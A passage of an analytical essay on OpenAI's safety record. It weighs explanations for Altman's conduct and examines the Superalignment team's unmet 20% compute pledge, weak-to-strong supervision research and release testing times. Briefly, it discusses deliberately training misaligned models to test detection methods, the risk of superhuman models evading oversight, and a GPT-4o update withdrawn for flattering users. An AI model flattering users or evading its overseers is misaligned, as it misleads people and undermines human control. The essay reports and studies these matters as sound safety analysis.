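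Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The note about lying is compatible with that testimony, because Brockman may have been trying to avoid making a promise he expected to break. The question about a billion dollars is harder to explain away. TechCentral.ie also reports that Brockman admitted he had invested nothing for his stake in OpenAI and had never made a $100,000 donation he pledged in 2015.

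The journal shows what Brockman wanted, but Altman may have wanted something else. Altman testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start and that his only financial interest in OpenAI is an indirect one through Y Combinator. This explanation fits Altman better if it is about the company's needs. Whatever he thinks about the future of the species, he has to find money for staff and computers before his rivals do.

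An email from 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, supports this version. Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before Stability AI or another rival did. He thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (trial exhibit, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026). Although he was writing privately to directors whose duty was to the mission, the reasons he gave in this passage were about competitors. He may still have had a safety motive, because fewer new laboratories might mean a calmer race.

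#### The Charter clause

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. Insiders call this the merge-and-assist clause, though "merge" here refers to joining two laboratories rather than people and machines.

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic, thought the clause was vital. Two laboratories close to AGI each have a reason to skip safety tests to finish first, and that reason disappears if one has promised to join the other. According to the New Yorker's account, which thezvi quotes, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that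 let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

This is probably the clearest known case of OpenAI giving up a safety commitment for money. OpenAI needed Microsoft's billion dollars, and Microsoft wouldn't have wanted its investment to end up with a competitor. Altman's hope of merging with AI doesn't explain the episode. Someone who cared mainly about reaching a good future with AI, and didn't mind who built it, should have wanted to keep the clause.

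### Altman's candor

When Amodei confronted Altman about Microsoft's veto, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and then got another colleague to confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Many of his colleagues tell similar stories. In 2023 Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, collected about seventy pages of Slack messages for the board and sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. At the trial he confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Toner testified that the directors dismissed Altman over a pattern of behavior "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Murati said that Altman had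 undermined her and didn't always tell the truth. Amodei had written in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

Most of the incidents are minor. Altman reportedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream. A case in India matters more for safety. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Microsoft had launched an early ChatGPT there before finishing a mandatory safety review, and Altman didn't mention it in hours of briefings to the board. Directors can't act on a missed review they don't know about, whatever their formal powers.

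When Musk's lawyer asked Altman in front of the jury whether he was "completely trustworthy", he answered, "I believe so." He acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him a liar. Some of those people have reasons to think badly of him, since Amodei and Murati run competing companies and Toner lost her board seat when he returned. But Amodei wrote his notes and Sutskever wrote his memo while they still worked at OpenAI, so later rivalry can't explain them. Sutskever soon changed sides and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did so to save the company from destruction, which doesn't mean he withdrew the accusation.

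After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal, and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the work. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI never published a report. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". thezvi considers the investigation mostly fake. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the firm's reasoning, but its finding about lost trust agrees with what Toner said under oath.

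This explanation can account for the difference between OpenAI's promises and its conduct, but not for the form the conduct took. People who deceive usually want something, so one of the other explanations has to supply the motive. A former board member suggested to The New Yorker that Altman badly wants the person in front of him to like him and cares very little about what happens when the deception comes out, which might be how the deception works. Such a person would promise safety researchers a generous budget and investors a fast launch, perhaps without planning to cheat either, and would disappoint whichever group had less power when the promises conflicted.

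### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI says that releasing AI is part of how it keeps AI safe. It calls this iterative deployment and explained it most fully in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023. It argues that a laboratory can't foresee everything people will do with a new system, so the laboratory should release a weak one while mistakes still do little harm, see what goes wrong and fix it before releasing a stronger one. In its view, this also gives governments and the public time to adapt, and Altman defended the early release of ChatGPT on the same grounds.

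OpenAI's second argument was that building AGI early, while computer chips were scarce, would make what followed slower and safer. Suppose the first AGI needs 1,000 chips. If the world has only 5,000 suitable chips at the time, there can be five copies of it, and further progress has to wait until factories make more chips. If the same discovery comes ten years later, when five million chips are available, there can be 5,000 copies within days.

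OpenAI presents its commercial side as part of the same strategy, because it could learn little from releases if it ran out of money. In its account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI writes that its structure had to change "to attract the capital necessary for the mission". Brockman told the jury that the company had stayed faithful to its purpose and created "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history".

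From the beginning, the founders thought about when not to release things. In January 2016, when OpenAI had no product to protect, Sutskever wrote to the others that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and Brockman made the same point to Wired's fact-checker. But Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", so OpenAI's early openness, which it presented as a public good, also had a competitive motive.

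Altman's own plans are hard to reconcile with the argument about chips. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal described his idea for a chip venture costing five to seven trillion dollars, which would have produced the abundance of chips that OpenAI had called dangerous a year earlier. OpenAI could reply that only idle chips are dangerous, because chips already used by existing AI systems wouldn't permit a sudden jump. That reply is fair if the chips keep running those systems, but their owner can move them to a new system in an afternoon.

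The bigger problem is that the doctrine can justify almost anything. If every release teaches OpenAI something and every dollar supports its mission, no commercial decision could count as evidence against the doctrine. To explain OpenAI's conduct, it has to rule some conduct out. In the 2023 statement, OpenAI said that it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and that it would change its plans if the risks of release came to outweigh the benefits. The doctrine therefore predicts that OpenAI will slow down when it finds serious dangers, even if that costs it money.

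### What to expect from each

The table shows what each explanation predicts. Altman's outlook has two rows because it leads to different conduct depending on whether he thinks a merge makes alignment unnecessary or requires it.

| Explanation | Safety spending | Speed of release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook: a merge makes alignment unnecessary | Low, even when money is plentiful | Fast, above all for products that bring people close to AI | Carry on, because delay is pointless |
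| Outlook: a merge requires alignment | High, including long-term research | As fast as alignment allows | Stop and repair the system |
| Money and competition | High where it helps sales, low for long-term research | Follows rivals and the need for funds | Stop if customers, courts or regulators might react, then resume quickly |
| Altman's candor | Large promises and smaller sums | Claims about testing that go beyond the tests | Late or incomplete disclosure |
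| OpenAI's own account | Rises as systems become more capable | Small steps that become more cautious | Slow down at real cost and change the next release |

Several of these predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is alignment work, but it also makes a better product, so a company that cares only about sales will pay for it. The money explanation and the first version of the outlook explanation both predict that research on controlling future superintelligence will get too few resources. After an incident, a careful company and one that fears a lawsuit may issue the same announcement. Their conduct six months later, when the public has lost interest, is more informative.

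The explanations can be tested against each other in cases where they predict different conduct. If OpenAI refused to fund long-term safety research in a year when it had more money than it could spend, the outlook would be a better explanation than financial pressure. If it broke promises it could have kept without losing anything, that would point to Altman's lack of candor. If it held back a profitable model for months while rivals gained customers, its own account would be the natural explanation, unless the model was so dangerous that releasing it would also have hurt the business.

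### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two explanations. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. To update, one multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

In this hypothetical example, a company promises its safety researchers a large budget and delivers only a small part of it. The example assumes that exactly one of the four explanations is the main cause of the company's conduct, and that an observer initially gives each a 25% probability. The figures below are invented. The 60% for the outlook averages 90% for a leader who thinks a merge makes alignment unnecessary and 30% for one who thinks a merge requires alignment.

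| Explanation | Before | Probability of the broken promise | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Altman's outlook | 25% | 60% | 29% |
| Money and competition | 25% | 60% | 29% |
| Altman's candor | 25% | 75% | 36% |
| OpenAI's own account | 25% | 15% | 7% |

The four probabilities in the third column add up to 210%, and each explanation's final figure is its probability divided by that total. For OpenAI's own account, that is 15 divided by 210, or about 7%.

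The broken promise seriously weakens OpenAI's account, because it is only a quarter as likely under that account as under the money explanation. But it is equally likely (60%) under the money and outlook explanations, so it doesn't help decide between them. An observer who considered money five times as likely as the outlook before learning of the broken promise would still do so afterward. A critic who documents the broken promise therefore makes a good case against OpenAI, but doesn't show that the merge had anything to do with it.

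Adding more examples doesn't help if each has a ratio of 1, because their product is still 1. If ten independent examples each favored the outlook slightly, with a ratio of 1.1, their combined ratio would be 1.1^10, or about 2.6. But ten decisions by the same executives, under pressure from the same investors, aren't independent, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### Anthropic and its pledge to pause

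Anthropic is a useful comparison. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to found it, after the quarrels over the Charter and Altman's honesty. It later adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required for more dangerous models, and pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

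Altman doesn't run Anthropic, so neither his hopes for a merge nor his character can explain its decision. Competition can explain it, and the new condition about a lead refers directly to competition. People who cared enough about safety to leave OpenAI still gave up a safety promise once keeping it might have meant falling behind. That makes it more likely that an ordinary chief executive in Altman's place, with no interest in a merge, would also have retreated from such promises.

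The comparison doesn't establish that OpenAI retreats for the same reason as Anthropic, because two companies can do similar things from different motives. The two also influence each other. OpenAI's releases are part of the competition Anthropic faces, so if Altman's outlook made OpenAI move faster, it may have contributed to Anthropic's decision.

The comparison does not clear Altman of the charge of dishonesty either. Anthropic changed its written policy, and anyone could read the new version and object to it, but Altman's former colleagues accuse him of letting people keep relying on a commitment after he had given it up.

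## The Superalignment team and what OpenAI has spent on safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work on controlling superintelligence, and promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem. It dissolved the team ten months later. Because the promise included a number, anyone can compare it with what the researchers say they received.

### The plan

Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, led the team together. They wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. They also wrote that OpenAI had no way to stop such a system from "going rogue".

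The usual method of aligning a chatbot, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model on people's judgments of its answers. It works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A reviewer can check a summary of a news article against the article, but if a superintelligence wrote a million lines of unfamiliar code, the reviewer could only reward whatever looked right.

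Sutskever and Leike wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good at this research as a person, and then use enormous amounts of computing power to expand its work. Building the first one would take three steps:

1. Train it. AI systems would help people judge answers that are too difficult to judge unaided, and the team would study how a model applies what it has learned to tasks nobody can check.
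2. Validate it. Automated searches would look for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Test the tests. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them, much as a laboratory checks a blood test on samples it knows to be infected.

The automated researcher has to be trustworthy before anyone can rely on its findings about trustworthiness. Aiming for human level first helps with this problem because people can still follow work of that quality, but they may not be able to keep up with the amount. If 10,000 copies each wrote one paper a week, a team of 25 people would have to check 400 papers each every week.

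This plan needed far more computing power than theoretical work would. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He also said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, so OpenAI was partly reorganizing existing work.

The announcement doesn't mention a merge. It treats superintelligence as a separate system that has to follow human intentions, a problem that Altman's 2017 essay mostly passed over. Altman still backed the project. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, he had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, then argued in the spring of 2023 for an in-house team instead. If he thought a merge would make alignment unnecessary, he had little reason to want a prize or a team, unless he wanted the announcement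 more than the research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The team published its main result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023. To study the supervision of superhuman AI before any existed, the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

They first trained the small model, which was about as capable as GPT-2 (from 2019), on correct answers. The small model then labeled new examples, making many mistakes, and they trained GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on correct answers to see how well it could do without the mistakes.

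Their measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, and GPT-4 would get 90% if it learned from correct answers. If GPT-4 gets 75% after learning from the small model, it has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, and the PGR is 50%. If GPT-4 copied the small model's answers exactly, including its mistakes, the PGR would be 0.

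On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with ordinary training. It could outperform its teacher because it had already learned a lot from text, and the labels mainly had to show it which task to perform. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to also reward GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers. This raised the PGR to nearly 80% and brought GPT-4's performance close to GPT-3.5's.

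For example, suppose the teacher labels a true sentence as false, but the student gives it a high probability of being true. Ordinary training pushes that probability towards 0%. If half the weight goes to the student's own answer, training pushes it only towards 50%, so the student moves less far from the correct answer.

Even with this improvement, GPT-4 with a weak teacher performed about as well as the previous generation of model. The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task much closer to real alignment work. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may work badly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

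Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, is too generous in describing the experiment as a success in getting a weaker AI to control a stronger one. GPT-4 had no aims that conflicted with its teacher's. Training a model to trust its own answers over its supervisor's helps when the supervisor makes a mistake, but it would be dangerous if the model was confidently pursuing the wrong goal.

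Other researchers took up the idea quickly. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), Sang, Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the teacher by combining several weak models. If three models are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among them is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single model, and human supervisors may well share many blind spots. For the later stage, Sang and colleagues proposed replacing the human teacher with an automatic evaluator and repeatedly upgrading it.

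*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) finds that the method depends on examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can recognize, and a harder one, which only the student can. In a film review, the word "terrible" might be the easy pattern and the sarcasm around it the hard one. The teacher labels the review correctly because of the word, and the student learns something about sarcasm from that label. If the student were a superintelligence, the difficulty would be finding enough examples with a pattern that people could recognize.

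*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey from the same month, still called OpenAI's study very preliminary. It listed basic open questions, such as how a strong model can learn reliably from noisy labels and whether several specialized teachers could replace one general teacher. OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team seven months earlier.

### What OpenAI promised

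OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, most of which comes from GPUs. Because of the words "to date", the promise covered only 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Many people took it to mean 20% of whatever OpenAI owned in any given year, which would have been far more.

Sutskever and Leike dedicated this computing power to aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute to that work, so OpenAI can fairly object to anyone who counts only the team's own chips. But the two described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate work that OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI later presented the 20% as a commitment to safety across the whole company, which would be a much easier promise to keep.

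Six people who knew how the team worked told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got an ordinary budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra GPUs between reviews, they routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team, and Murati was among those who made the decisions.

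In the passages thezvi quotes from The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share of OpenAI's compute at between 1% and 2%. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

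OpenAI did not respond to Kahn in 2024. It told The New Yorker that it disputes the researchers' belief that it kept better hardware for work that made money, but this denial does not address the figure of 1–2%.

Most of this evidence is anonymous, though Leike made the same complaint about computing power under his own name. Some of the people who spoke to Kahn may also have spoken to The New Yorker, so the anonymous sources can't be counted as ten independent witnesses. They may also resent how OpenAI treated their team. But speaking to a reporter could have cost them a lot of money, because former employees had signed agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticized it. Some of Kahn's sources were afraid of losing theirs. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, was embarrassed by it and would remove it, and that OpenAI had never used it.

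OpenAI could have kept its promise with old chips, because the promise covered compute secured by July 2023, and those chips would look old by 2024. But old chips do less computation. If the 1–2% figure counts chips, and each old chip did a third as much as the average one, the team had between 0.3% and 0.7% of OpenAI's computing power.

### Could growth explain the shortfall?

A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows. The table shows what share the promised 20 units would make up if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and tripled its total every year. The last column shows the same for 5 units, because one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each year or 5% a year for four years.

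| Time since July 2023 | Fleet | Share if the team has 20 units | Share if the team has 5 units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 months | 250 | 8% | 2% |
| 1 year | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 years | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 years | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If the team had held all 20 units from the start, it would still have had about 8% of the fleet when OpenAI dissolved it. Growth alone could explain the reported 1–2% only if the fleet had grown ten- to twentyfold in ten months.

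The fleet's growth and the least generous reading of the promise can together nearly explain it. Five units would have been 2% of the fleet after ten months, which is the top of the reported range. The same source mentioned a third reading, in which the team would get 1% or 2% for three years and most of the remainder in the fourth. Under that reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise in May 2024, but it then shut down the team before the fourth year.

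Murati's reported answer counts against both of these readings. If OpenAI's executives had thought they owed the team only 5% a year, she could have told Leike that he was getting roughly what they had promised. Her answer that the commitment had never been realistic makes sense only if she thought it was much larger. The refusals also count against them, since a company that planned to deliver the computing power in stages could at least have told the team what the stages were.

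OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received as "secured". If so, part of the promised compute wouldn't have been available during the first year. That would excuse a slow start, but it wouldn't excuse giving the team mostly the worst of the chips already running.

Because the amount was fixed, the promise gets easier to keep as OpenAI's computing capacity grows. If that capacity did triple annually, 20% of the 2023 total would have been under 1% of what OpenAI had by July 2026. In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the pledge, and its answer didn't make clear which reading was right. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as Sutskever and Leike wrote it, with other researchers doing the work.

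### The end of the team

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, after sending the other directors memos about him, and never came back to work after Altman returned. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever no longer helped direct the team and that nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the failed dismissal. One disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different causes. If the shortage began with the dismissal, it was probably a result of Sutskever's defeat, whereas a shortage from the beginning would mean that OpenAI had never seriously planned to deliver the 20%.

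Leike also clashed with Altman over Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars for chips. Altman told an internal meeting in early 2024 that the safety teams had been "looped in". According to The New Yorker, Leike then sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved the plan.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and explained why two days later. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He ended by telling the remaining staff that he was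 counting on them to change OpenAI's culture, according to Goldman (2024).

On the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI moved its roughly 25 members to other groups. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They called for a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would now focus on testing the models it was developing rather than on theories about controlling future ones.

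There is a reasonable case for that choice. Nobody in 2024 knew how a superintelligence would work, so research on how to control one could easily have been wasted. Testing a model that OpenAI was about to release would find faults that mattered right away. But the contrast with theory is unfair to the Superalignment team, which had planned from the start to experiment on existing models and had done so with GPT-4. Its research differed from product testing because it was about what happens once people can no longer judge the results, which can't be learned from a test that relies on human judgment.

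On 28 May, 11 days after the news of the dissolution, OpenAI published a blog post announcing a safety and security committee, which would review its practices for 90 days and then send recommendations to the full board. Such a committee can improve decisions about a model, but it doesn't replace the team's 25 researchers. OpenAI also revealed in the post that it was training its next frontier model (Fortune, 2024).

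By August 2024, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had left OpenAI, as had the co-founder John Schulman and others, according to Fortune (2024). Counting Burns, Kirchner, Wu, Sutskever and Leike, at least 5 of the 12 researchers who signed the weak-to-strong paper had gone. Researchers sometimes leave because a rival offers more money or freedom, and Leike went to Anthropic. But if OpenAI hoped the team's members would continue their work elsewhere in the company, it had already lost some of the people best able to do so.

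### Later teams and present work

Later in 2024, OpenAI also disbanded AGI Readiness, a group that studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked in the group, testified in Musk's lawsuit that people at OpenAI used to talk often about AGI and safety, but that "over time it became more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Her answer is more credible than most praise of OpenAI because she was a witness for Musk's side.

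In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, and it dissolved the team in February 2026. Despite its name, the team was not a successor to Superalignment, so its creation and closure provide little evidence about research on controlling AI.

OpenAI does a good deal of other safety work. It publishes evaluations of its models alongside its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness, the group that deals with dangerous capabilities. Altman said this would let him "sleep better tonight". However, OpenAI declined to tell TechCrunch how it now approaches AGI alignment. The refusal is odd, since in 2023 OpenAI explained its approach in detail and asked researchers everywhere to help.

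In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He is its second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board, and his appointment fulfilled a promise OpenAI had made to California's attorney general. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics, grants that OpenAI met the deadline about six weeks early but suspects a public-relations move, because the appointment followed an uproar over the company's safety practices. Public relations may explain the timing, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen a director who knew less about safety and was less likely to object.

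These efforts don't add up to a figure comparable with the 20%. Only part of the Foundation's $25 billion commitment is for protection against AI risks, and only some of that protection would involve alignment. The engineers whom OpenAI moved to security work in 2026 were mostly responding to immediate dangers. OpenAI's total safety spending could therefore rise every year even if it spent very little on the problem it gave the Superalignment team.

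Altman explained why safety researchers keep leaving by telling The New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes" don't fit much of the traditional work on AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This is the nearest thing in the record to an admission that his outlook affects who does safety research at OpenAI, but he didn't connect it with a merge. A manager who disliked long theoretical arguments, or who thought the field had spent years worrying about the wrong problems, could have said the same. Altman's view seems to have changed since 2015, when he recommended Bostrom's book, one of the founding texts of traditional AI safety work.

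### How OpenAI compares

If Altman's outlook made OpenAI neglect long-term safety, OpenAI should do worse in that area than companies whose leaders don't share his outlook. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. One of the index's six categories is existential safety, which covers a company's plan for keeping control of very advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

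| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

OpenAI shares the highest grade for existential safety, a D+. The experts called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". Some also doubted two popular research methods, studying models' internal workings and reading their written reasoning, because finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

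The experts praised OpenAI's strong outside testing and its call for institutions that could slow AI development. Among other things, they recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results, and bring its positions on legislation into line with its promises. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' actions.

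Broken promises are common across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames the retreat on a more extreme race between companies.

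These grades are opinions, and the institute has opinions too. One of its indicators rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, although that indicator counts towards a different category. The experts used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover what happened at OpenAI that summer. The grades also don't measure spending, because a company could earn a good one for publishing its plans clearly while giving its researchers few chips.

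Even so, Musk hopes for a symbiosis of humans and AI and Altman wants something similar, but Musk's company got an F for existential safety while Altman's tied for first place. Two cases can't establish much, but they give no sign that hoping for a merge determines how a company treats existential safety.

### Which explanation fits

Money and competition explain the refusals well. GPUs were scarce and expensive in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI couldn't use the ones it gave the Superalignment team to run ChatGPT or train the next model. The New Yorker put the value of the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. The team's research might protect humanity one day, but it wouldn't bring in revenue soon. An executive with no opinion about merging with machines could easily have turned down the requests for these reasons.

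Scarcity doesn't explain why OpenAI made such a large promise. Leike later called it "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that the promise was useful to OpenAI even if it was never kept. Researchers who might have left for a rival stayed because they expected the chips. This fits the view that Altman promises whatever the situation requires, as does Murati's remark that the commitment had never been realistic. The pledge looks hollow, but thezvi's heading, "Superalignment Was Always Fake", is too strong, because Sutskever made the team his main research focus and it produced a result that others built on.

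Another possibility is that someone chose a round number without asking the people who allocate chips whether they could spare enough. Kahn's source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. Carelessness would explain the shortfall in the first few months. By the time Leike had complained and executives had refused repeated requests, they knew about it. OpenAI could then have corrected its public promise, but it closed the team instead.

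OpenAI's own account, that it grows more cautious as its systems grow more capable, fits the evidence worst. If that were so, it should have given more support to research on superintelligence as the expected date approached. Altman and Brockman had an honest argument for favoring tests of current models, but they made it only after Leike had left and complained in public. If OpenAI had changed its mind for scientific reasons, it could have announced the change and explained what would happen to the 20%.

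The Superalignment team had 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, worth around $50 million to $100 million at the New Yorker's valuation, for less than a quarter of the planned four years. OpenAI was reportedly the largest investor when Merge Labs raised $252 million in 2026. It may therefore have put more money into connecting brains with AI than into its best-known attempt to keep AI under control. Unlike a research budget, though, the investment gave OpenAI shares it can sell. OpenAI was also much richer by then.

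The people who refused the team's requests don't fit this explanation well either. Kahn's sources named McGrew and Murati, and nobody has reported that either hoped to merge with AI. Altman could have overruled them and apparently didn't, which makes him responsible for the broken promise. But a chief executive who only wanted the chips for ChatGPT would have done the same.

OpenAI's spending on safety in 2026 would be better evidence than its spending in 2023. Keeping the original promise would now take only a small share of its chips, so a shortage of chips is a much weaker excuse than it was. If OpenAI published the 2026 figure and it was still close to zero, money would explain less of the company's conduct, and Altman's "vibes" would deserve more attention.

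## Release pace and safety testing, 2022 to mid-2026

A company can also devote time to safety by holding back a finished model while people test it. OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-4 for six months, but two years later it reportedly gave the testers of its newest models only days.

The table lists OpenAI's main releases from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. "Documented" means OpenAI has published or confirmed the central facts. "Reported" means they come from journalists' sources. A dash means none of the accounts discussed below gives a testing time.

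| Model | Release | Testing time | Safety dispute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Six months | Features said to have approval; early test in India | Reported |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | – | Whether it needed safety approval | Reported; OpenAI plays it down |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | One week | Tests squeezed to fit the launch date | Documented |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – | None discussed here | – |
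| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | – | None discussed here | – |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Days, for new models in general | Testers call the pace reckless | Reported |
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | – | Flattery of users; OpenAI withdraws it | Documented |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | None discussed here | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | – | Whether OpenAI had passed its own limit | Break-out documented, rating disputed |

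### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

Brockman found the wait to release GPT-4 painful. "Every day it's sitting idle is a day lost for humanity," he told The Atlantic for *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*. OpenAI waited, although it had no product rules at the time requiring it to.

A joint OpenAI-Microsoft committee reviewed new features for safety. In late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes research by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation adds that Toner had asked for the paperwork, and names two features that lacked approval. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further for their own tasks), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

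The two accounts are consistent, although Toner may be the source of both. A safety committee had reason to worry about fine-tuning, because a user who can retrain a model may be able to train away its refusals. Neither account includes a specific reply from OpenAI. The company's general answer is WilmerHale's finding that the board didn't dismiss Altman over product safety.

As another director, Tasha McCauley, left the December meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had made an early release there without the required review, and Altman hadn't mentioned it. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft was testing GPT-4 or an early version of ChatGPT. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the review "just was kind of completely ignored".

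In OpenAI's defense, Microsoft ran the release, and The New Yorker found that these lapses didn't cause a security crisis. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi thinks the damage may be permanent because text from the experiment ended up in the training data for later models. That is possible but hard to test.

### GPT-4 Turbo

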